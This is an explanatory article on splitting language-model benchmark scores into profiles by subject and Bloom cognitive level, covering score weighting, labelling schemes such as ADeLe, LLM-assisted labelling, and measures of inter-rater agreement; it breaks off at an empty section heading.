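# Splitting language-model benchmark scores by subject and cognitive level: how it is done and what it can show

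## What one benchmark score hides and what a profile claims to add

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many language models to compare them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Many benchmarks look like school or university exams. Each question has an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark's makers consider correct, and the question and its key together are called an item. A script checks the model's answer against the key and marks it right or wrong. The share of items the model gets right is its accuracy, and its accuracy on the whole benchmark is its total score. Leaderboards are public tables that rank models by such scores, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model.

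*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice papers for real exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% overall, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, roughly the same as guessing. The overall score was therefore a poor guide to its performance in either subject. Current models score far higher, but their overall scores can hide similar differences.

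A profile lists a model's accuracy on each part of a benchmark, and each part is called a cell. MMLU was already divided into cells because its makers collected the questions by subject. Some researchers now pool questions from several benchmarks and replace the original labels with two new ones for each question, its academic subject and the kind of thinking it seems to need. They hope this will show developers where a model is weak, and perhaps why.

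### The total score as a weighted average

Take a benchmark with N items and divide it into cells so that every item falls into exactly one. If cell c holds n_c items and the model answers k_c of them correctly, its accuracy there is a_c = k_c / n_c. The total score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, which one can rewrite as

total score = Σ k_c / N = Σ (n_c / N) × a_c

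The overall score is the sum, across all cells, of each cell's share of the items multiplied by the model's accuracy in that cell. This holds exactly for any choice of cells, as long as every item belongs to exactly one cell.

The weights n_c / N depend on how many questions of each kind the makers collected, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives the counts for 56 of the MMLU subjects. The median is 173 items, but the smallest subject has 91 and the largest has 1,534, so the largest counts about 17 times as much as the smallest in a plain total.

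The tilt can be steeper. Du, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SuperGPQA*, assembled 26,529 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines. Science, engineering and medicine supply 77.2% of them, and sociology supplies 143 questions, about half of one percent. The team had not set out to make science count 69 times as much as sociology. It gathered a similar number of reference books for each of 285 subfields, and more of the scientific and technical questions then survived its filters for quality and difficulty. (The team does defend the result, as suited to a test of complex reasoning.)

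Leaving a subject out gives it a weight of zero. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes two leaderboards from the same Stanford project, one with all 57 MMLU subjects and one with only five: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. The scores on the two often differ.

The alternative is subject averaging, which computes the accuracy in each subject and then averages those accuracies with equal weight. The plain total uses item averaging instead. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two models take a test with 150 mathematics items and 50 biology items.

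| | Mathematics (150 items) | Biology (50 items) | Item average | Subject average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 correct (80%) | 20 correct (40%) | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 96 correct (64%) | 44 correct (88%) | 70% | 76% |

Each model gets 140 of the 200 items right, so they tie on a leaderboard. But B is stronger in biology and the other model is stronger in the other subject, so someone who wants help with biology homework should not treat them as interchangeable. Subject averaging puts B well ahead, but only because it raises biology from a quarter of the score to a half. This weighting is no more neutral than the plain total, because it depends on where someone drew the subject boundaries. If biology were split into botany and zoology, biology as a whole would carry two thirds of the score.

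In results that Du and colleagues published in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero both scored 60.24% overall, but R1-Zero led in education, by 60.54% to 53.31%, and o1 led in science, by 61.76% to 59.93%. The education gap is about four times as wide in percentage points, but it amounts to only 35 questions, compared with 180 in science. Du and colleagues also report each model's average by subfield, field and discipline, and some pairs of models change order depending on which average is used.

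A profile cannot be worked out from a total score, because many different profiles fit a total of 60.24%. Building one requires the model's result on every item, and developers often publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level results should be released because nobody can reason properly about what drives a benchmark score without them.

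### The two axes

The first axis is academic subject, the field of study a question belongs to. Subjects can be broad or narrow, as in SuperGPQA, which divides 13 disciplines into 72 fields and those into 285 subfields.

The second axis is cognitive level, the kind of thinking a question requires. Most researchers who use this axis borrow it from Bloom's revised taxonomy, a scheme from education. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, traces the scheme to Benjamin Bloom of the University of Chicago's examinations board. Bloom wanted universities to swap exam questions so that each would have fewer to write, which required a common way to classify them. His group first met in 1949 and published its scheme in 1956. The 2001 revision has six levels. In the table below, the questions for Remember, Apply and Analyze are shortened from examples that Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025),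 in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, took from existing benchmarks. The other three are invented.

| Level | What the person answering has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve a fact from memory | Which vitamin supplies the coenzyme for the oxidative decarboxylation of pyruvate? (Thiamin) |
| Understand | Work out what a text, formula or graph means | A graph of a car's speed against time is a flat line above zero. How is the car moving? |
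| Apply | Carry out a known procedure | What is the body mass index of a patient who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 99 kg? (32) |
| Analyze | Take a problem apart and see how the parts bear on each other | How many real solutions does e^x + x − 2 = 0 have between 0 and 1, and how many elsewhere? (One and none) |
| Evaluate | Judge something against a standard | A proof that 1 = 2 divides both sides by a − b, where a = b. Which step is invalid? |
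| Create | Put elements together into something new | Design an experiment that separates a plant's response to light from its response to gravity. |

The levels run loosely from simple to complex. Krathwohl says that the revisers relaxed the strict hierarchy of 1956 and let the categories overlap. Explaining something (Understand) can be harder than executing a routine procedure (Apply). The levels also should not be read as a scale of difficulty for language models. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about teaching, caregiving and diet, with equal numbers at each level. A question's level helped predict whether a model would answer correctly, but the direction of the effect differed between domains, and accuracy did not fall with each higher level.

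Multiple-choice questions are also an awkward fit for the top level, Create. Zhang and colleagues' example describes a teacher who has designed a new course, and the test-taker picks the role this illustrates from a list of options, without creating anything.

Crossing subject with cognitive level gives a grid, with one cell for, say, chemistry at the Apply level. Combining the levels gives a score for each subject, and combining the subjects gives a score for each level. These combined scores are the grid's margins, and they can be similar even when the cell scores differ widely. Suppose there are 25 items each for physics recall, physics application, chemistry recall and chemistry application, and a model gets 20, 10, 10 and 20 of them right. Its accuracy is 60% in both subjects and at both levels. A second model that gets 10, 20, 20 and 10 right has the same margins, but it is stronger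 in physics application and chemistry recall.

### From built-in subjects to relabelled pools

Hendrycks and colleagues had already split MMLU scores by subject and looked for patterns. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical ones heavy in mathematics or calculation. The labels recorded only subjects, so the researchers had to guess which kinds of thinking were difficult for the model. They suspected that it picked up facts more readily than procedures, and in one check GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but did not reliably follow it.

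Bloom's levels came in later. According to Zhang and colleagues, a different team, whose first author is also called Zhang, used a set of exercises with cognitive labels, MoocRadar, to diagnose language models across the levels in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also report that Thomas Huber and Christina Niklaus mapped prominent benchmarks onto the taxonomy in 2025 and found that they emphasized mostly lower-order skills. But a benchmark usually mixes levels, and one label for the whole cannot separate them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the individual questions in 23 benchmarks. *RouterArena* (2025), a platform for testing systems that decide which model should handle a query, labels a pool of questions by both subject and Bloom level, mainly to make sure that the pool covers a wide range. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels questions by both in order to publish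 a grid of model scores.

Other teams also relabel existing questions but use different labels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces the single level with graded ratings of how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the resulting pool holds 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings for each question. *Beyond Scores* (2026) prompts a language model to act as an expert in mathematics education and list the abilities a question requires, with reasons. *SkillEval* (2026) regroups 9,523 questions by skill, so that one cluster can include questions from several benchmarks. Its cluster for the quadratic formula has 451 questions, mostly from a mathematics benchmark, but 20 come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they need the same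 algebra.

### Four claims a profile can support

Suppose a profile shows that a model correctly answered 20 of 50 organic chemistry questions at the Analyze level. People may use that figure to make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Descriptive: the model answered 20 of these 50 questions correctly.
2. Generalizing: it would answer about 40% of similar questions correctly.
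3. Diagnostic: it fails because it is poor at analysis, and not because it lacks knowledge of chemistry.
4. Predictive: it will do badly at new tasks that call for chemical analysis, such as working out why a synthesis went wrong.

The descriptive claim depends on little more than a correct answer key and honest marking. Labelling a question "Analyze" is a judgement, though, and a different labeller might have put some of the 50 questions at another level.

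Generalizing from the 50 questions means treating them as a sample from a larger set, but they are rarely a random sample. Someone took them from textbooks and old exams and kept those that passed a filter. Testing specialists call this a question of content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. The number of questions also matters, since a model that gets 20 out of 50 right could have an underlying success rate well above or below 40%. Still, labels can generalize to questions that were not used to build the profile. *SkillEval* reports on a held-out item where either of two skills should help, keeping to a word count or adapting a dialogue into Urdu. Accuracy was 97% among models with only the first skill, 42% among those with only the second, and 12% at baseline.

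The main claimed benefit of the two-axis grid is diagnosis. Li and colleagues, for instance, want to distinguish gaps in knowledge from gaps in reasoning. But a model may also score low in an Analyze cell because the questions there are longer, come from a harder source, or offer ten options where other cells offer four. A diagnosis therefore needs evidence of construct validity, meaning that the items measure the ability named on the label. *Measurement Without Validity* lists two kinds of evidence: scores should correlate with other measures of the same ability, and they should not correlate with measures of unrelated abilities. If, after controlling for overall strength, models that do well on Analyze questions in chemistry do no better than others on Analyze questions in physics, the label probably does not reflect a general ability to analyze.

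The claim that a profile predicts performance has to be tested against how the model later performs on new tasks. The demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* serve partly to make such tests possible. Researchers feed them to a second program, an assessor, which forecasts whether a given model will succeed on a given question. Forecasts about exam questions are easier to check than forecasts about laboratory work, and accuracy on exam questions does not guarantee accuracy on laboratory work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even evidence that a model has a capability does not by itself show that the benchmark result will hold in practice.

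The list is ordered by ambition, but the steps do not strictly depend on each other. An assessor could forecast failures well without anyone knowing their cause, just as an insurer can set premiums by age without knowing why young drivers crash more. A correct diagnosis may also be of little help in predicting how the model will do on a new task where it has search tools, more time or a person checking its work.

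## Choosing the subject and cognitive categories

Anyone building a profile has to choose its categories before labelling the questions, and that choice limits what the profile can show. If nutrition questions are part of a large medicine category, a model that is good at medicine and bad at nutrition will look fairly good at both.

### Subject labels

The simplest choice is to keep the labels that came with each source benchmark, but these may not match once questions from several benchmarks are pooled. *ADeLe v1.0*, a project website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists the original labels for questions pooled from 20 benchmarks. The label "chemistry" covers 368 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 142 from SciBench, a set of college science problems. Another 1,723 chemistry questions come from ChemLLMBench, which labels them by task, such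 as "reaction prediction" and "molecule design". A chemistry score based on the original labels would therefore include only 510 questions and leave out the 1,723 from ChemLLMBench.

Labels also differ in how finely they divide a subject. MMLU-Pro's 425 mathematics questions in this pool share one label, while the competition problems from Omni-MATH are divided into seven branches, such as algebra and number theory. Merging the Omni-MATH branches with a lookup table is easier than splitting the MMLU-Pro questions, which requires reading each one.

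Relabelling the whole pool under one scheme removes these mismatches, but it adds the new labeller's mistakes, and the resulting category scores can't be compared directly with published ones. It also requires choosing where to draw the boundaries between subjects, which differ from scheme to scheme. *SuperGPQA* has separate disciplines for medicine, law and agriculture, while the ADeLe project counts knowledge of all three as applied science, together with engineering, education and business. It makes sense to store the old label next to the new one so that anyone can trace an odd result back to its source.

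The next choice is how finely to divide the subjects. SuperGPQA set a minimum of 50 questions for each of its 285 subfields, and the average is 93. That is enough for a rough score in each subfield, but not enough to split each one by cognitive level as well. Crossing the subfields with Bloom's six levels gives 1,710 cells with an average of 15.5 questions. Using the 13 broad disciplines instead gives 78 cells with an average of 340, although sociology would still have just 24 questions per level. Broad disciplines can also hide differences within a subject, because a model that is strong in one branch of engineering and weak in another may get a middling score overall. If labelling takes little effort, it is safer to label finely and merge categories later.

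Most schemes allow one subject per question, which suits only questions that draw on a single subject. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the paper behind ADeLe, a question about a 58-year-old man gets 5, the top rating, for knowledge of applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning. A labeller who had to choose one subject would probably choose medicine. If a model got the arithmetic wrong, the mistake would then lower its medicine score. Across a large pool of questions, the mathematics cell ends up with mostly pure mathematics, and the calculations used in medicine and engineering go into other cells.

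Questions with two subjects are counted twice. If 20 questions out of 100 have two labels, the cells hold 120 entries, and their weighted accuracies no longer add up to the total score. Counting each of those 20 questions as half a question in each of its two cells fixes this, but it assumes that both subjects matter equally.

Most schemes put questions that fit none of their subjects in a category called "Other" or "Others". In the ADeLe pool, the MMLU-Pro categories add up to 5,431 questions, of which 429 are under "Other", more than under any named subject except biology. Such a category contains small subjects, borderline questions and questions the labeller could not place. A developer cannot tell from a low score there what to fix, and "Other" scores from two schemes are not comparable, because the contents of the category depend on which subjects each scheme names. The builder should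 read a sample of these questions and give any subject that recurs its own category. The remaining questions have to stay in the profile so that the cells add up to the total.

### Four schemes for cognitive demand

Bloom's taxonomy is the usual choice for the second axis, but there are others.

| Scheme | Categories | Original purpose | What each question gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's revised taxonomy | Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate, Create | Classifying teaching goals and exam questions | One of six levels |
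| Webb's Depth of Knowledge | Recall, Skill or concept, Strategic thinking, Extended thinking | Checking that school tests match the curriculum | One of four levels |
| TIMSS cognitive domains | Knowing, Applying, Reasoning | Planning an international school test | One of three domains |
| ADeLe demand scales | 18 scales for abilities, knowledge and other sources of difficulty | Explaining and predicting the performance of AI systems | 18 ratings from 0 to 5+ |

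Norman Webb, an American education researcher, developed Depth of Knowledge in the late 1990s. It grades questions on four levels by how complex the thinking they require is, not by how many people answer them correctly. Recalling an obscure fact is hard, but it still belongs to the lowest level, recall. The highest level covers work that takes days or weeks, such as planning and conducting an investigation. A multiple-choice question cannot require such work, so most benchmarks can use only the lower three levels.

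TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school. Its organisers set each cognitive domain's share of the test before anyone writes the questions. For eighth-grade mathematics in 2019, they aimed for 35% knowing, 40% applying and 25% reasoning. Someone who relabels old benchmarks can't set these shares, but can still use the three domains. Using three domains instead of six levels leaves twice as many questions per cell on average. The domains are also broader, so finding a flaw in a proof and working out how many solutions an equation has both count as reasoning.

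### Objections to Bloom's levels

One objection to using Bloom's levels is that they may not form a hierarchy. If they did, one would expect a model's scores to fall or stay the same from each level to the next. In *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) give average scores by level for ten models and conclude that models generally do better at the lower levels. But every model except Phi-3-mini scores higher on at least one level than on the level below it. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.89 on Understand tasks and 0.93 on Apply tasks. The evidence is weakest for Remember, the lowest level, which has only one task. Each question lists a few things, such as three animals, and the model must count them. This hardly tests memory, and elsewhere in the paper Huber and Niklaus call the task simple reading comprehension. This evidence does not disprove the hierarchy, because the tasks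 at different levels also differ in length and difficulty.

Another objection is that the verbs teachers use to recognise a level can fit more than one. "Identify" fits Remember if the question is about the capital of France, and Evaluate if it is about the flaw in an argument. "Explain why the sky is blue" can call for understanding or for repeating a textbook paragraph. A teacher at least knows what the class has covered, but someone labelling questions for a language model usually cannot tell whether a published solution was in the training data, which would turn an Analyze question into a Remember question.

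The most important objection for a profile is that level is easily confused with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues put the body mass index question from the previous section at Apply, though it takes only a division that a schoolchild can do. They also put a complex analysis question at Apply, about a function that maps the whole complex plane into the real axis, because answering it means applying a known theorem, but this one needs university mathematics. If most Apply questions in medicine resemble the first and most Apply questions in mathematics resemble the second, comparing a model's scores in the two cells shows little about its ability to apply knowledge. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the ADeLe research, describes the same problem with tests of "reasoning", where one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test and below 15% on a demanding one.

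Supporters can reply that teachers already know Bloom's levels and that labelling with them is quick. Zhang and colleagues' prompt defines each level in one sentence and adds one worked example, whereas the ADeLe rubrics contain 324 example questions, three for each of six ratings on 18 scales. The doubts about the hierarchy also matter less if the levels are treated as six kinds of question, with no claim about their order. That is probably good enough for a first look at what a pool contains, but it is a weak basis for explaining why a model fails. The supplement to *General Scales* also reports that Bloom levels predict success less well than ADeLe ratings do. Switching to Webb or TIMSS would not stop cognitive level from being confused with difficulty, because their categories also contain both easy and hard questions.

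### ADeLe: rating every demand at once

Researchers from Cambridge, Microsoft, Princeton, Valencia and elsewhere developed ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They started from an earlier list of abilities, each of which a task either needed or did not, and turned each yes-or-no judgement into a scale.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge: natural science, applied science, formal science (such as mathematics and computing), social science and the humanities, and everyday matters. The last two cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, which matters because a model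 may have memorised a common question. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question. Ten easy additions that must all be right are harder than one, but they require no better arithmetic. The team also records the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options, but does not count it among the 18 scales.

A rating of 0 means that the question does not need the ability, and 5+ covers level 5 and above. The levels depend on how rare success would be among people. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer, and each further level makes the group ten times larger. The same question can have a high level on one scale and a low level on another. In a classic psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is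 where Sally will look. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, this may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The ratings lead to a profile in five steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the original work, reads the rubrics and rates every question on all 18 scales. This gives 289,944 ratings, which agree well with those of human raters.
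2. The model under test answers all the questions, and the researchers mark the answers.
3. The researchers take one scale at a time and sort the questions by their rating on it. At each level they keep only questions with no higher rating on any other scale, so that some other demand is less likely to explain a failure.
4. They work out the share of correct answers at each level.
5. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on the scale.

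The curve is a logistic function:

probability of success at demand d = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (d − a)))

Here a is the ability and s sets how steeply the probability of success falls as d increases. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The team records the area under the curve instead of a. The two numbers are almost the same unless the model is very weak, and the area has the advantage of never being negative.

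For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions pass the third step. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered about 62% of them correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3. If s were 1, a model with this ability would correctly answer 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions, so an ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can answer every question up to level 4.

The main advantage of the ability score over accuracy is that it depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions. If someone copied each of the 699 level-5 questions in this example 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. The ability score also does not depend on which other models took the test, unlike scores from many of the methods that testing specialists use. Because questions and models share the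 same scales, one can compare them directly. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

Several of the objections to Bloom's levels don't apply to ADeLe, but it has problems of its own. The third step partly brings back the single label. The question about the 58-year-old man has 18 ratings, but it counts only towards the applied science curve because its highest rating, 5, is on applied science. Which questions remain after this step also depends on which demands happen to occur together in the pool. Some scales have few questions, and the curve for understanding other minds is based on only about 300.

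The results for strong models need particular care because some of the 15 models in the study have abilities above 5, the highest level in the rubrics. For these models, the 50% point lies beyond the hardest questions, so its position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. It also depends on an artificial data point that the team added, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the weight in the fit. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the problem will be worse for later models that answer most level 5 questions correctly. The team also intends level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, but acknowledges in the supplement that testing specialists disagree about whether such scales can support these comparisons.

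A profile that adds up to the total score still requires an accuracy for each cell, because abilities on 18 scales do not average to a percentage. The two approaches can be combined, for example by keeping subjects as the cells and using the demand ratings to check whether a weak subject simply has harder questions.

### Which Bloom levels existing benchmarks cover

A profile can use only those of the six levels for which questions exist. Huber and Niklaus collected the benchmarks that developers used in their technical reports on GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and other models of that period. They counted subtasks separately, which gave 43 tasks, and two annotators with a background in computer science agreed on a level for each.

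| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Remember | 1 |
| Understand | 11 |
| Apply | 15 |
| Analyze | 16 |
| Evaluate | 0 |
| Create | 0 |

These counts only partly support the emphasis on lower-order skills. Of the 43 tasks, 27 are at the three lower levels, but the most common level is Analyze. The tasks may still include Evaluate questions despite the zero count for that level, because each task got one label for all its questions. Huber and Niklaus point out that in MMLU's college biology section, one question may need simple recall and another analysis or evaluation.

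Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual questions. Their 23 benchmarks contain about 247,000 questions, from 90 in a mathematics competition set to 54,530 in Xiezhi, a test of knowledge across many fields. They report that Remember and Understand dominate, that exam-like collections have more Analyze and Evaluate questions, and that Create is nearly absent everywhere. They show the share for each level only in radar charts, so there are no counts to compare with Huber and Niklaus's. Their account of mathematics is also somewhat inconsistent, because they list it among the areas where Remember and Understand stand out but describe another chart in which mathematics benchmarks lie towards the higher levels.

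The same study includes an index of how evenly each benchmark spreads over the categories, from 0 for a single category to 1 for a perfectly even spread. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gets 0.21, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, gets 0.67. These figures seem to combine Bloom's six levels with four types of knowledge, rather than measure coverage of the levels alone, because a companion measure exceeds the maximum possible with six categories. The researchers also conclude that commonsense benchmarks have broad coverage, but the average they cite is for MMLU and similar tests. The detailed results swap the names of these two groups.

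In both studies, however, the Create category is almost empty, and relabelling cannot change that because it only sorts existing questions. Suppose that 40 questions in a pool of 20,000 really belong in Create, or about three for each of 13 disciplines. If the labeller also mistakenly puts one in every 200 of the other questions there, it adds about 100 wrong ones, and most of the "Create" score then comes from questions that require no creation.

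Filling these cells requires new questions, and Evaluate is easier to fill than Create. For Evaluate, Huber and Niklaus suggest fact-checking tasks, where a model judges whether a text supports a claim and a script marks the judgement right or wrong. For Create, they consider tests of writing and giving advice, but people or other models have to judge the results, usually by comparing one answer with another. Such a comparison can show which answer is better, but it doesn't give a share of correct answers to list alongside the other levels. Until suitable questions exist, the builder can leave the cell blank or merge the top levels into one category named for what it contains.

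### Letting the questions suggest the categories

Another approach starts without a scheme and groups the questions by what they seem to require. In *EvalTree* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model first describes the skill behind each question in a short phrase. A second program turns the phrases into lists of numbers, so that similar skills lie close together. A clustering method then divides the questions into groups and divides those groups again, and the language model names each group. The resulting tree has broad capabilities near the top and narrow ones further down, and the researchers search it for groups where the model being tested does unusually badly.

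This can reveal a weakness that nobody would have thought to make a category for, such as one type of counting problem. There are no empty cells, and the tree can have more branches where there are more questions. It also helps a developer decide which training examples to collect next, since a category like "counting arrangements with restrictions" is more useful for that than "Analyze".

The disadvantage is that the categories are specific to one pool of questions. If someone adds a benchmark or uses a different model to write the descriptions, the groups can change, and last year's scores for each group can no longer be compared with new ones. Categories that researchers derive from the models' scores can be unstable too. The supplement to *General Scales* describes two such studies from within a few months of each other. One found three underlying factors and the other found only one,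 probably because they had tested different models. A tree with hundreds of groups will also contain some where a model scored badly by chance, so a weakness found this way needs checking on fresh questions. The tree also has branches only for questions in the pool, so it doesn't show which skills are missing, whereas in a fixed scheme an empty Create row would show the gap.

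## Labelling the questions and checking the labels

Once the categories exist, each question needs a subject and a level. Labelling 20,000 questions at two minutes each would take one person about four months of full-time work. Most teams therefore use a language model to assign the labels, and people check a sample.

### The usual procedure

STEMVerse, in which Li and colleagues pooled 20,374 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, is a typical example.

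1. The researchers pool the questions and discard the labels from the source benchmarks.
2. GPT-4o reads each question together with its answer and picks one subfield from a fixed list, such as fluid mechanics, or "Others".
3. Under a separate prompt, GPT-4o picks one of Bloom's six levels.
4. Master's and PhD students with a background in the field review a random 10% of the questions in each discipline. If they dispute a label, another expert looks at it.

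The subject prompt does not allow "cannot judge" as an answer. GPT-4o has to give an ambiguous question the most likely label, so the data do not distinguish guesses from confident choices. Asking for a second-choice label would take little extra work and would show which questions are borderline.

The prompt for the levels briefly defines each one and lists some typical verbs, such as "solve" for Apply, "compare" for Analyze and "construct" for Create. It also warns that a hard question may need only memory and that a multiple-choice question may need analysis. The verbs can be misleading, like "identify" in the previous section. For example, "construct a binary search tree from these numbers" is routine work for a student who has taken the course. *From Memorization to Creation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only a list of verbs to label 1,404 computer science questions, and placed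 322 of them (23%) at Create. Some of these may ask for a new design, but a verb list cannot separate them from the routine ones.

STEMVerse's reviewers checked about 2,000 questions. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.87 to 0.92 across the four disciplines, but in their main text they do not name the statistic or say whether the figures cover subjects, levels or both. Nor do they say there whether the figures compare the reviewers with GPT-4o or with each other. *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, a review of earlier studies, notes that many of them also do not fully explain how they calculated reliability. If 0.9 is the share of labels that the reviewers accepted, then about 2,000 labels in the whole pool are open to dispute, and correcting the sample fixes only a tenth of them.

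The reviewers also judged labels that GPT-4o had already assigned, which is a weaker check than labelling the questions themselves. One STEMVerse question, labelled Analyze, asks which of the four fundamental forces can never be described by a pure gauge theory. A reviewer may accept that label because the question involves comparing four forces, but might also have accepted Remember, because physics students learn the answer as a fact. Li and colleagues asked whether each level "reasonably" described the thinking required, and for many questions two levels are reasonable. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that most labels are defensible, but not that someone else would have chosen them.

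In a blind check, people label the sample without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers then compare the two sets. This takes longer and will usually show lower agreement, but it reveals which levels the model confuses. The sample should include extra questions from the small cells, since a random 10% of a 30-question cell is only about three questions.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two people label the same 100 questions, and nearly all of them are at Apply.

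| | Second person: Apply | Second person: Analyze |
|---|---|---|
| First person: Apply | 88 | 5 |
| First person: Analyze | 5 | 2 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of questions to which both give the same label. Here it is (88 + 2) / 100, or 90%.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each person puts 93% of the questions at Apply and 7% at Analyze. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 87% of the questions. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and researchers often call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. The value is low here because the two people agreed on only two of the 12 questions that at least one of them labelled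 Analyze. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, works for more than two people.

**Weighted kappa** treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. It gives every pair of labels a penalty, adds up the penalties, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

With squared weights, the penalty is 1 for confusing Remember with Understand and 25 for confusing Remember with Create, which is five levels away. Disagreements of one level are common. In *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, a study of 173 paediatric exam questions, 40% of the coders' disagreements were one level apart, either in Bloom level or in clinical relevance. In the example above, weighted kappa is also 0.23, because the two people used only two neighbouring levels, so every disagreement has the same penalty.

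**rWG**, the within-group agreement index, is meant for ratings on a numerical scale. For one question, its usual definition is

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

If Bloom's levels are numbered from 1 to 6 and each rating is equally likely, the expected variance is (6² − 1) / 12, or about 2.92. Two identical ratings have a variance of 0, so rWG is 1. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so rWG is 0.83. For ratings two levels apart, it is 0.31. The average rWG in the example is 0.98.

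The same 100 pairs of labels give 90%, 0.23, 0.23 or 0.98, depending on the measure, so a figure of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the name of the measure.

In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026), three experts and three language models examined 85 exam questions from a Turkish medical school. One task was to flag questions whose answer options did not match in structure. The experts flagged eight questions by majority vote, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged four different ones. They still agreed on 86% of the questions, because neither flagged the other 73. Kappa was −0.07, which means they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

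### How well experts agree on Bloom levels

Experts often disagree about a question's cognitive level. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, Karpen and Welch (2016) asked teachers at a college of pharmacy to assign six exam questions to levels. The teachers chose the correct level only 46% of the time, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.25. Accuracy rose to 81.8% when the researchers merged the six levels into three: knowledge, comprehension with application, and everything above. Some of that rise is automatic, because merging six categories into three raises the chance of a correct random guess from one in six to one in three. *A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy*, which used 30 questions and teachers from several disciplines, also found that merging the levels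 this way improved accuracy.

Aydin and colleagues' experts did worse, although all three held doctorates in medical education. Working blind, all three chose the same level for 11 of the 85 questions. Two of the three agreed on another 57, and all three chose different levels for the remaining 17. Fleiss' kappa was 0.117.

Some studies report much better agreement, but under easier conditions, so they don't show that experts can reliably sort questions into all six levels. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* reports a kappa of 0.67 between two of its authors, who used only the three lowest levels. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports 0.782 between two people labelling medical exam questions, but this was a weighted kappa with squared weights, and they placed no question above Apply. *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated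 multiple-choice questions with Bloom's Taxonomy* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports weighted kappas of 0.74 to 0.86, but its two investigators rated how well dental questions fitted each level and did not have to choose one.

This makes it hard to say what a correct label is. Researchers usually take the majority vote of several experts as the reference. When Aydin and colleagues' experts all disagreed, the team used the lowest of the three levels they had chosen, and this rule decided a fifth of the reference labels. For a benchmark profile, merging levels that experts cannot tell apart is probably better than reporting all six separately with doubtful labels.

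### How well language models match the experts

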